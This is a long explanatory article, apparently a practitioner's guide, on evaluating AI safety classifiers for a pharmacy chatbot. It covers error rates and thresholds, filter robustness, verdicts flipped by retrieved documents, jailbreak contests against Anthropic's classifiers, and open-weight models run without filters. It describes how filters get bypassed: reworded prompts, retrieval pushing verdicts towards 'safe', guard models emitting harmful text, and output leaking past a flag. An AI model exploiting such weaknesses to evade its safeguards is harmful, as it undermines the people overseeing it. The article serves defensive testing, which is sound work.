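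Both kinds of result depend on the test material. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which examined models' own refusals in ten languages, warns that poor translations can distort the comparison. It found no existing test set that was both written by people in each language from the start and fairly comparable across languages. A pharmacy with many Polish-speaking customers should therefore test the classifier on real Polish messages. It should also calculate the false positive rate for each language separately, because an acceptable average could hide a much higher rate of wrongful blocks for one group of customers.

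### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

All these scores treat the labels as correct, but people often disagree about them. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from a widely used collection. The new labels matched the old ones on 72% of the prompts, and agreement between the new annotators was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.55). The researchers had picked prompts that were difficult for classifiers, so agreement on ordinary messages should be higher. Even so, in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one annotator marked 161 pairs as harmful and another marked only 103 of the same pairs.

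*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes of annotator disagreement: mistakes in following the task, unclear rules and differences in values. A second reading can correct a mistake and a better policy can fix an unclear rule, but when people's values differ, someone has to decide for the organisation.

Wrong labels are a particular problem at low false positive rates. Suppose the labellers overlook five harmful messages in every 1,000 that they mark as harmless. A classifier that flagged exactly those five would appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%, five times a target of 0.1%, despite making no mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a review of 1,420 apparent failures of its own classifier and attributes many of them to bad labels. The developers had an interest in that conclusion, so reviewers should not know which classifier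 is under test.

### Whose harmless messages the filter blocks

Wrongful blocks affect some customers more than others. Words like "kill", "overdose" and "inject" are common in harmful messages, so a classifier may flag a customer who asks what kills head lice or a diabetic who asks where to inject insulin. A low overall rate of wrongful flags can hide this disparity. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on 450 harmful requests and a larger number of ordinary chatbot messages, then reset its threshold. Wrongful flags on other ordinary messages fell from 1.4% to 0.6%, but on XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, they rose from 0.4% to 13.7%.

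Some of these blocks would be dangerous for the pharmacy's customers. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets needs an answer at once, and a refusal could delay treatment. The pharmacy chain should measure its false positive rate separately on questions about overdoses, poisons, needles and controlled medicines.

### Setting the threshold on the operator's own traffic

The operator should first write the policy and have two people label the same few hundred messages independently. If they disagree because the policy is unclear, the operator should revise the policy before anyone labels more messages.

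The next step is to collect a random sample of real traffic, with names and other personal details removed. To measure the false positive rate, staff need to read only the messages the classifier flags, because nearly all the traffic is harmless, so the sample size is close to the number of harmless messages. At the rates in the worked example, the classifier flags 289 of 20,000 messages, and 199 of those are harmless. Dividing 199 by roughly 20,000 gives a false positive rate of about 1%. A sample of 2,000 would produce only about 20 wrongful flags, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%.

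Recall is harder to measure. The 20,000 messages include about 100 harmful ones, and the ten that the classifier missed are among more than 19,700 that it passed. Staff can read more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, as long as they correct for sampling those messages more heavily when they calculate recall. They can also add harmful messages from old complaints or write some to fit the policy. With 200 harmful messages, a measured recall of 90% means the true figure for messages of that kind is probably between 85% and 94%.

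The operator can now compare the candidate classifiers at the same false positive rate and choose a threshold for the best one. The following example uses invented figures for 100,000 messages a day.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Extra wrongful blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 55% | 0.1% | 225 | 100 | – |
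| 0.80 | 75% | 0.3% | 125 | 299 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 1% | 50 | 995 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 95% | 3% | 25 | 2,985 | 80 |

The last column compares each threshold with the one above it. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 catches 25 more harmful messages and blocks 1,990 more harmless ones, or about 80 for each extra catch. If the operator thinks missing a harmful message is as bad as wrongly blocking 20 harmless ones, it should stop at 0.50. If a miss is only as bad as wrongly blocking five, 0.80 is better.

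The consequences of these errors depend on what happens to a flagged message. The pharmacy could block messages that score above 0.80 and send those between 0.50 and 0.80 to a pharmacist. That would reduce wrongful blocks from 995 to 299 a day, but about 770 conversations a day would need a pharmacist, and only 75 of them would be harmful.

A threshold that fits the sample may not fit new messages, so the operator should measure both error rates again on messages that weren't used to choose it. *ConformalGuard* examines conformal calibration, a way of setting the threshold to limit how often new harmless messages are flagged. In its simplest form, the operator ranks the scores of 999 harmless messages and flags a new message only if it scores higher than the tenth highest. A new harmless message is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance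 of landing in the top ten and being flagged.

This works only while new messages resemble the old ones. Karne trained another version of Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in several wordings and set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless messages. The classifier flagged 0.7% of a new set of such messages, but 16.1% when they were reworded less directly. The operator should therefore repeat the measurement after any change to the classifier, the policy or the customer base, and test evasive prompts and prompts with retrieved passages separately.

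Between measurements, the daily number of blocks gives an early warning. In the worked example, the expected number is about 1,445, and a doubled false positive rate would raise it to 2,440. A wave of hostile messages could also cause such a rise, so someone should read a sample of the blocked messages before changing the threshold.

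## Testing whether the filters hold in use

A filter with low error rates on an operator's ordinary traffic can still fail when the text it reads changes. Some users phrase harmful requests in unfamiliar ways, the retriever may add several paragraphs to a short question, and a few people keep trying until something gets through. In each case the operator controls the software and the filters are running, so any harmful content that reaches the user is a bypass.

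### Prompts the classifier has not seen before

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study, making their harmful purpose less obvious. A model scored a point for flagging a harmful prompt or letting a harmless one through.

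Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

These accuracy figures are hard to compare because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A model that passes nearly everything therefore scores much higher on the public set. The last two columns of this table are estimates of recall alone, which assume that each model handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

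| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
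| NVIDIA's safety guard v3 | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |

The estimates are rough, partly because Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. They still change the picture for some models. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught few harmful prompts in either set, so nearly all of that loss comes from the mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard's recall, however, fell by about 61 points, and WildGuard's by 46. (Young gives no such comparison for the tenth model, a community version of the original Llama Guard.)

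One possible cause is that a classifier's training data included the public prompts and their labels, so it could score well by memorizing them. Developers can include test prompts by accident, because public collections often borrow from one another. A classifier could also learn the typical style of a collection without having seen the prompts in the test. Or the new prompts may be harder because their purpose is less obvious. Young acknowledges that the study can't separate these explanations.

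An operator could learn more by writing two new sets of prompts, one as direct as the public prompts and one less direct. If the classifier does poorly on both, that would suggest it depends on prompts or styles seen in training. If it does well only on the direct set, that would suggest it has trouble with indirect wording.

The sample of new prompts is small, with a margin of error of about eight points, and Young may have favoured wording that seemed likely to succeed. Neither problem could easily explain a 61-point drop. The exact recall on new prompts is less certain and would probably differ for prompts from a pharmacy's customers.

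Granite Guardian 3.3 looks more useful to most operators than Granite Guardian 3.2 or the small Llama Guard 3, despite its larger gap. It caught only slightly fewer of the new harmful prompts and judged 88% of the harmless ones correctly, while the other two models each mishandled more than a third of the harmless prompts. Young suggests that operators who expect new attacks might prefer models with a small gap, such as those two, but a small gap doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, because one that flagged prompts at random would have no gap.

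### When the guard model answers the prompt

Two of the ten models sometimes replied to a prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's safety guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Some replies contained the harmful material the models were supposed to block. Young's software detected the replies by their length and conversational style, and a manual check of a sample confirmed the pattern. This probably happens because developers build many guard models from chat models, and the guard models can fall back on that earlier training.

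Customers don't normally see a guard model's output, so the main danger is that the application misreads it. A parser that searches for "safe" or "no" could find either word in a long output and let the message through.

How a system handles missing verdicts can change a filter's results considerably. Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and passed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so presumably received no readable verdict. A system that let those prompts through (failing open) would stop only 49.9% of the harmful prompts, while one that blocked them (failing closed) would stop 87.5%. Failing closed would also block about 34% of the harmless prompts, compared with 26% when failing open.

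An operator can limit the guard model to a few tokens of output, which prevents long replies. If the application calculates a score from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", it should check that the two add up to nearly 1. When most of the probability falls on other words, the model is probably about to write something other than a verdict, and the application should treat the check as failed.

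A classifier's accuracy can also depend on the prompt template. Young tried seven templates with five of the models. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A published score may therefore not apply to an operator who uses the same classifier with a different template.

### Verdicts that change when documents are added

Retrieval changes the text in another way. If the application sends the whole assembled prompt to the input filter, a question of ten words may arrive with several hundred words of leaflets. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured how often such additions change a classifier's verdict. They call each change a flip:

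flip rate = verdicts that change when documents are added / all verdicts compared

If a classifier labels 1,000 questions with and without documents, and 80 of the labels differ, its flip rate is 8%. This test is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing the correct labels. But a flip can correct a mistake as well as cause one, and a classifier that labeled everything safe would have a flip rate of zero.

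The researchers tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and the two gpt-oss models, which they turned into classifiers by giving them Llama Guard's prompt. For the input test, each model labelled 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by BM25. For the output test, the models labelled 54,179 responses from eight chat models, each once with the question alone and once with the question and documents.

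| | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five models | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Share of flips for the worse | 72% | 64% |

All the questions in the input test were harmful, so every flip from "unsafe" to "safe" was an error. The responses were not labeled as harmful or harmless, and the 64% comes from 150 flips that the researchers judged by hand, 30 for each classifier.

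Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate as an input filter, at 24%, and about 90% of its flips were for the worse. At those rates, adding documents to 500 harmful messages would make it miss about 108 that it had caught and catch about 12 that it had missed.

The same model was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards as an output filter. The smaller gpt-oss model showed the opposite pattern, with the second-lowest flip rate on inputs and the highest on outputs (15%). An operator who plans to use one classifier on both inputs and outputs needs to test it on both.

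She et al. treat the Wikipedia paragraphs as harmless. An et al. found a harmful answer in about 5% of similar sets of paragraphs, so a few of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable. But verdicts on harmful questions usually changed from unsafe to safe, which a harmful paragraph would not justify.

### One document or ten

One document was enough to produce most of the flips, which suggests that prompt length was not the main cause. As an output filter, the smaller gpt-oss model had a flip rate of 12.4% with one document, 15.5% with eight, and slightly less than that with ten. The other models' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points with more documents.

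More documents made the flips more harmful in some cases. On harmful questions, 55.1% of Llama Guard 4's flips were for the worse with one document, compared with 94.7% with ten. Retrieving fewer documents may therefore reduce the damage, but it won't make the verdicts stable.

Random paragraphs also flipped verdicts, although slightly less often than relevant ones for four of the five output filters. Replacing BM25 with an embedding retriever lowered most flip rates but did not eliminate the problem.

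The researchers also tried 1,569 harmless questions, chosen because classifiers tend to flag them by mistake. Adding documents changed about 14% of the input verdicts, and two thirds of those changes corrected an error. Ordinary encyclopedia text seems to push input filters towards "safe", which reduces false alarms on harmless questions about poison but also makes the filters more likely to miss harmful ones. An operator who tested only harmless questions could easily conclude that sending the documents to the filter made it more accurate.

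Two general remedies helped only a little. Giving the larger gpt-oss model more room to reason reduced its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The smaller gpt-oss model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the filters to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate for three of the five input filters and all five output filters, but it raised the share of flips that were for the worse in four of the input filters.

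### What to show the classifier

It seems better to leave the documents out than to tell the classifier to ignore them. For most systems, that suggests the following arrangement.

| Check | What the classifier reads |
|---|---|
| Input filter | The customer's message and the earlier conversation |
| Document check | Each passage by itself, when staff add it to the collection |
| Output filter | The customer's message and the model's answer |
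| Grounding check | The model's answer and the retrieved passages |

The application code has to call the input filter before filling in the prompt template and keep the original question for the output filter. Operators should check this in any framework they use, because the last "user message" in the software's records may be the assembled prompt.

The output filter should sometimes check the retrieved documents too. For example, if the pharmacy's chatbot answers "follow the second leaflet" and displays the leaflet beside its answer, the filter should check both. The documents can also help a particular classifier. For Llama Guard 3, 10 of the 30 hand-labelled output flips on harmful questions were for the worse, so adding the documents corrected more verdicts than it spoiled. The sample is small, so an operator would want to repeat the comparison before relying on it.

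### Anthropic's private classifiers

Most users who write unusual prompts aren't trying to defeat a filter. The best-documented case of filters under deliberate attack is a closed system, the classifiers around Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic keeps these classifiers private, trains them for a narrow subject and can update them when they fail.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Its "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. The team used a language model to generate training examples from the rules, then trained an input filter and an output filter on those examples. The classifiers dealt mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

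Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that works on most questions in a subject. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No report contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. However, the prototype filter also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

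A revised version was much more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 generated bypass attempts, in which 86% succeeded against a Claude model that relied on its refusal training alone and 4.4% succeeded when classifiers were added. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and the computation required rose by 23.7%.

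The 86% applies to attempts Anthropic had selected because they worked on a model without safety training, not to harmful requests in general. Many of these attempts used techniques already known to be effective. On a sample of prompts from the earlier contest, a model with refusal training alone gave harmful answers 14% of the time. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers greatly reduced harmful answers in both tests, but the rate without them depended on how the researchers chose the prompts.

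A public trial in February 2025 was a harder test of the revised approach. Over a week, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the trial, whereas in normal use it could have updated them after the first success. It also told participants when an answer was detailed enough to count, which a real attacker would have to find out some other way.

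One apparent success in the earlier contest came from a mistake in the software around the output filter. The filter correctly flagged the harmful text, but the software let up to 128 more tokens through. Checking only the classifier's labels would have missed this mistake.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer together with the prompt. An answer can look harmless when it is judged without the user's question. This supports giving the output filter the question, even when the retrieved passages are left out.

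Running a larger classifier on more text took 50% more computation, so the team added a first stage that needs less. In the final version, this stage is a linear probe, a small classifier that uses the internal values Claude already produces while it writes. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, and the software then combines the two scores.

In this table, a serious bypass is an approach that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

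| System | Computing cost compared with the old design | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version of its classifiers adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

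The improvement in security is less certain because the testers found few serious bypasses. If the old design and the final version were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the final version would occur by chance about one time in seven. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. Those figures come from different tests, and the 0.38% is an increase in refusals over a model without classifiers. Among the systems in the table, refusals fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the intermediate versions refused less. The rate also includes any correct refusals.

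An operator of an open-weight model could build a similar probe, since the method needs only the model's internal values and labelled examples. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token. However, the probe they trained flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifier, which would matter to a pharmacy.

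Combining the probe with the separate classifier caught more bypass attempts than either did alone. Karne found little benefit from pairs that flagged a request whenever either monitor did. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the two scores and applied a threshold to the average, which may explain part of the difference in results. Averaging takes almost no extra computation, so it is worth trying before giving up on a second filter.

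### How long a system withstands expert testers

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. This result depends on who did the testing, since the same programme also found none for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts later did, using substantial effort and automated tools.

Government testers have had similar success. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but one model took 40 times as much expert effort to bypass as another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against "the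 best defended systems". Later that year, its testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

The differences between companies are large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, covers four models that their developers host. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each, using publicly documented techniques, and estimated the cost of finding one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts this cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of more than $14,200.

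These tests measure whole systems, including refusal training, so they can't show how much the filters contributed. They do show that bypassing a well-defended service can take a lot of time and resources, but none shows that a filter can't be bypassed.

### Public and private classifiers

The pharmacy chain can't expect a public guard model to match Anthropic's results. Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject, and few operators could afford thousands of hours of expert testing. A downloadable classifier is also easier to test against than a hidden one, because anyone can study a copy for as long as they like without the operator noticing.

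Anyone can examine a public classifier and improve it, so Young could measure the weaknesses of public models and publish them, as could She and colleagues. Young left out commercial filters because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. Sharma and colleagues understandably withheld some details of their system for security, but this means outsiders have to trust the developer more or wait for a body such as the AI Security Institute to test it.

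An operator can combine the two approaches by starting with a public classifier and keeping its own policy, threshold and test messages private. It can also train the classifier further on its own examples, although it then needs to check again for wrongful blocks. These private additions make the system harder for outsiders to predict, but they don't repair weaknesses in the public model. Because the operator hosts the system, staff can also watch for repeated blocked attempts and update the filter after a failure. None of this helps when users run the software themselves and can switch the filters off.

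### A test plan for the whole system

The pharmacy should test a complete copy of its chatbot, with the same model, retriever, prompt template, thresholds and streaming settings as the version customers will use. For every message, the software should save each filter's input and output, the model's answer and the text shown to the customer. Without these records, staff may not know where the system failed.

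The test needs harmful requests covered by the pharmacy's policy, each in a plain version and a reworded one. The people who reword them shouldn't know how the classifier labelled the originals, and the operator should keep the messages private so that they don't end up in someone's training data. The test should also include harmless questions of the kind that filters tend to block by mistake.

This example uses invented figures for 200 harmful requests.

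| | Plain wording | New wording | New wording with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Input filter blocked the request | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Model refused or answered harmlessly | 17 | 80 | 66 |
| Output filter withheld a harmful answer | 2 | 21 | 29 |
| Harmful answer reached the customer | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Failure rate of the whole system | 0.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |

New wording cut the input filter's recall from 90% to 45%, but the model and the output filter stopped most of what it missed. Adding retrieval then raised the failure rate, although the input filter's results stayed the same because it checked only the questions. In this example, the model refused less often when it had documents, so the first places for the operator to check are the model's instructions and the output filter. Because the samples are small, the true rate behind the measured 4.5% could be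 from about 2% to 8%.

Staff should also run each filter with and without the retrieved passages and calculate its flip rate, the share of verdicts that change. Reading 50 of the changed verdicts is usually enough to see whether most went from right to wrong. If they did, staff should leave the passages out of the filter's prompt.

Next, several people from outside the team should try to get forbidden answers for a fixed number of hours, using only the access a customer has. The operator should decide in advance which answers count as successes and pay for them. The report should include the number of hours, attempts and bypasses, and whether any single approach worked on many questions. The hours matter because finding no bypass in 1,000 hours is much stronger evidence that the filters hold than finding none in 10.

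A separate test should cover software faults, such as a classifier outage, an unreadable verdict, or a flag raised halfway through a streamed answer. In each case, staff should check what the customer's device received, including any text that arrived after the flag.

After fixing a failure, the operator should repeat the tests with newly written messages, because a good score on the failed prompts proves very little if staff have added them to the classifier's training data. The full test is worth repeating after any major change to the system, and a shorter version can run every month on recent wording from real traffic.

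## What happens to the layers when users run the model themselves

The filters, the leaflets, the prompt template and the code that connects them to the model in that test plan are all on the pharmacy chain's computers. A customer who downloads the same model to run at home gets none of these, and the model works without them.

### Why removal needs no attack

Adding the two filters to the earlier formula gives the operator's whole system:

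r = G(i ⊕ D<sub>k</sub> ⊕ q)

reply = r if F<sub>in</sub>(q) and F<sub>out</sub>(q, r) are both "safe"; otherwise a stock refusal

In a hosted system with both filters, the input filter checks the user's prompt and the output filter checks the model's response. If the input filter blocks the prompt, the model doesn't generate a response. The file that the developer publishes contains only the model, so a user who runs it themselves and loads it in the ordinary way sees its responses unfiltered. That user has no filter to switch off and may never have heard of moderation classifiers.

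Some developers also publish a guard model, but users have to download, run and connect it separately. Someone with a single graphics card could leave it out just to save memory.

LoRA-Guard adapters and linear probes need less memory, but they also depend on the surrounding software to run them and act on their scores. A developer could write software that won't start without the filter, but the user controls which software runs the weights. If the developer instead trained the check into the weights, it would no longer be an add-on layer, and its strength would depend on how well it resisted tampering.

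All of this follows from how the programs fit together, not from experiments. But researchers need measurements to find out how many people run models without filters and what they do with those models.

### Each layer after a download

| Layer | After a plain download | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Missing | Install one under any policy, or do without |
| Documents and retriever | Missing | Build a collection from any documents |
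| Instructions in the prompt | Missing, or a default that came with the software | Write new ones |
| Refusal training | Present | Change it by tampering |
| Output filter | Missing | Install one under any policy, or do without |

Unlike losing the filters, losing the retrieval component mostly makes answers less accurate, even for users with no bad intentions. If a patient asks a bare copy of the model about cancer treatment, the model receives neither the guideline passages that reduced false answers in the tests by Vollmer and colleagues nor the instruction to admit gaps that helped in Mohammadi's tests.

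Losing the retriever may make answers to harmful requests safer, since An and colleagues found that most models gave more unsafe answers with Wikipedia paragraphs than without them. A user who replaces the documents is a greater concern. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that models conveyed harmful answers far more often when they had an article containing them, so a user who hosts the system can make it less safe than the bare model by choosing different documents, without changing the weights. But a user who already has the article gains mainly convenience from having a model summarise it.

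Entrepreneur's opinion article *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* recommends open weights to businesses partly because engineers can keep the model fixed while they improve the prompts and the retrieval layer around it. Open weights give everyone else who downloads the model the same freedom to change what surrounds it.

### Who makes the argument, and on what grounds

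Casper and colleagues list open research problems for safeguards with "distinct implications" for open-weight models, which they define as safeguards that suit open releases and that users can't trivially disable. They leave out content moderation because users can trivially disable filters for harmful outputs, and developers use these filters on closed models too. The paper concentrates on choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing tampered models, releasing models in stages and tracing copies. The researchers did no experiments on filters, but their argument didn't require any.

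The UK AI Security Institute reaches the same conclusion in its overview of the available techniques, which it rates using the "best guesses" of its safeguards researchers rather than test scores. The institute considers choosing training data carefully and giving auditors full access to the model before release among the most important techniques, and neither is an add-on layer. The overview groups filters with watermarks and similar labels on AI-generated content. Users can remove these labels too, but the labels still help researchers study how such content spreads.

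These two sources are less independent than they look, because four people who worked at the institute co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues. It therefore helps that companies with a commercial interest in open models concede the point. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their joint guidance that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once organisations hold the weights, though a provider can still enforce its filters on its own service. The July 2026 industry letter that Microsoft published also accepts that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

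The guidance also says that open weights alone don't determine how risky a system is, because its use and the surrounding safeguards matter too. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that safety depends on everything around the model, including permissions, guardrails and logs. This is correct for a pharmacy chain, but it offers no reassurance about a hostile user who self-hosts the model, because that user decides what surrounds it.

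The disagreement is easier to settle when the evidence is matched to the decision it is meant to support. An operator deciding whether to open a chatbot to customers should test the whole system, including its filters, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights should test the model alone, because some users will run it without the added layers.

### Comparing a hosted chatbot with its downloaded weights

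DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models and also runs a public chatbot on them. The chatbot may block questions that a downloaded copy answers. A filter on the service could cause this difference, but so could hidden instructions in the chatbot's prompt, a different version of the model, or compression of the downloaded copy to fit a smaller computer.

The company can separate these causes more easily. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports safety results with and without the external risk control system that the company adds to the model in its official service. Because the model is the same in both cases, the difference between the results measures the effect of the external system. The results without it reflect whatever safety the weights contain. Only those results apply to users who host the model themselves, although a reader looking for the best score in the report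 would probably choose the results with the system.

Outsiders can run the published weights themselves, but they can reach the external system only through the service, where the company may change it at any time. To check such a comparison, they would need to put the same questions to both on the same day and compare the answers one by one. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Downloaded weights refuse | Downloaded weights answer |
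|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot blocks or refuses | 140 | 160 |
| Hosted chatbot answers | 10 | 190 |

The hosted chatbot refused 300 of the 500 questions, and the downloaded model refused 150. They both refused 140 of these questions, so at least part of the behaviour is in the weights. The chatbot's filter could account for at most the 160 questions that only the chatbot refused, and some of those refusals may have other causes. If the chatbot shows part of an answer and then withdraws it, an output filter is probably the cause. A polite refusal in the model's usual style is more ambiguous, because either the weights or a hidden instruction could have produced it.

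The 10 questions in the remaining cell also matter. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same copy can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Asking each question several times would show how much of the table is due to this randomness.

### Surveys of self-hosted servers

Researchers cannot see a model on a home computer unless its owner exposes it to the internet. Several security companies have searched for publicly reachable servers, mostly those running Ollama, a popular program for downloading and running open models.

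The largest survey is *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they made 7.23 million observations of 175,000 servers in 130 countries. About 23,000 of the servers, or 13%, produced most of the activity. SentinelLABS describes all the servers as operating outside the guardrails and monitoring that commercial platforms provide by default. This describes where the servers run, and some owners may have installed their own filters.

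The survey has some evidence about safeguards, but it concerns instructions rather than filters. The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, for roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). That is just under 2% of all the models observed, but the prompts of the other three quarters are unknown. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) reports that 201 servers used prompt templates that remove safety guardrails.

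The 201 servers out of 175,000 are only those whose owners used a recognisable template to remove safeguards. The count leaves out owners who never installed a filter and those who ran a model with its refusals already trained away, so it is not evidence that nearly everyone keeps safeguards on.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, of which only 2% (about 735) required a login. The company sells privacy software and benefits from alarming numbers, but a missing login is fairly easy to verify. A server could have a login without a moderation classifier, or the reverse, because the login controls who can use the model and the classifier controls what they can use it for.

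On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 examined the lists of installed models on 7,675 open Ollama servers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that 4,209 of them (54.8%) showed signs of access by strangers. The lists contained telltale markers on 3,091 servers and models loaded from a bare IP address on 1,817. Some of the markers may have come from automated scans by people who never used the models.

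SentinelLABS counted 175,000 servers, including every one that appeared at any time in almost ten months, while Rapid7 found 7,675 in a single-day sample, so the lower figure doesn't mean that owners have been securing their servers. The two surveys also seem to have reached different parts of the internet. China had about 30% of the servers in the SentinelLABS survey, but in Rapid7's, Germany had the most, with 17%, and China had 15%.

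All of these surveys miss the most ordinary case, a person who installs Ollama and keeps the default settings. Ollama then accepts connections only from that person's own computer, so a scan will never find it. Surveys can also miss filters that a careful operator has put in place. If the pharmacy's filters run in its application code, a scan of the model server alone would find none, even though every customer's message passes through two.

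There seems to be no good public estimate of how many self-hosted models run with a moderation classifier. Measuring this by sending harmful prompts to strangers' servers would raise legal and ethical problems, and a refusal wouldn't show whether it came from a classifier or from the model itself. A survey of a random sample of organisations that run open models would be more informative, especially if it asked which classifier they use and when they last tested it. It would still miss private individuals, and people with something to hide wouldn't answer honestly.

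### Why coverage matters more than recall

The missing estimate matters because a filter's effect on all copies of a model depends on how many requests it gets to read. Let c be the coverage, meaning the share of all harmful requests that pass through a filter, and R the filter's recall. The share of harmful requests that no filter stops is then

unstopped share = c(1 − R) + (1 − c) = 1 − cR

| Coverage | Recall 90% | Recall 95% | Recall 99% |
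|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (one operator's service) | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 55% | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 91% | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| 0% (users without a filter) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the pharmacy's own service, raising recall from 90% to 99% cuts the unstopped requests by nine tenths. Where coverage is 10%, the same improvement makes almost no difference, and getting more operators to install a mediocre filter would achieve more. (The underlying model may still refuse some of the unstopped requests.)

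The share of messages that pass through a filter can be much higher than the share of installations that have one. Suppose 1,000 people run their own copies without a filter and send 20 messages a day each, while one operator runs a filtered service that receives 20,000 messages a day. Only one installation in 1,001 has a filter, but that filter checks half of all the messages.

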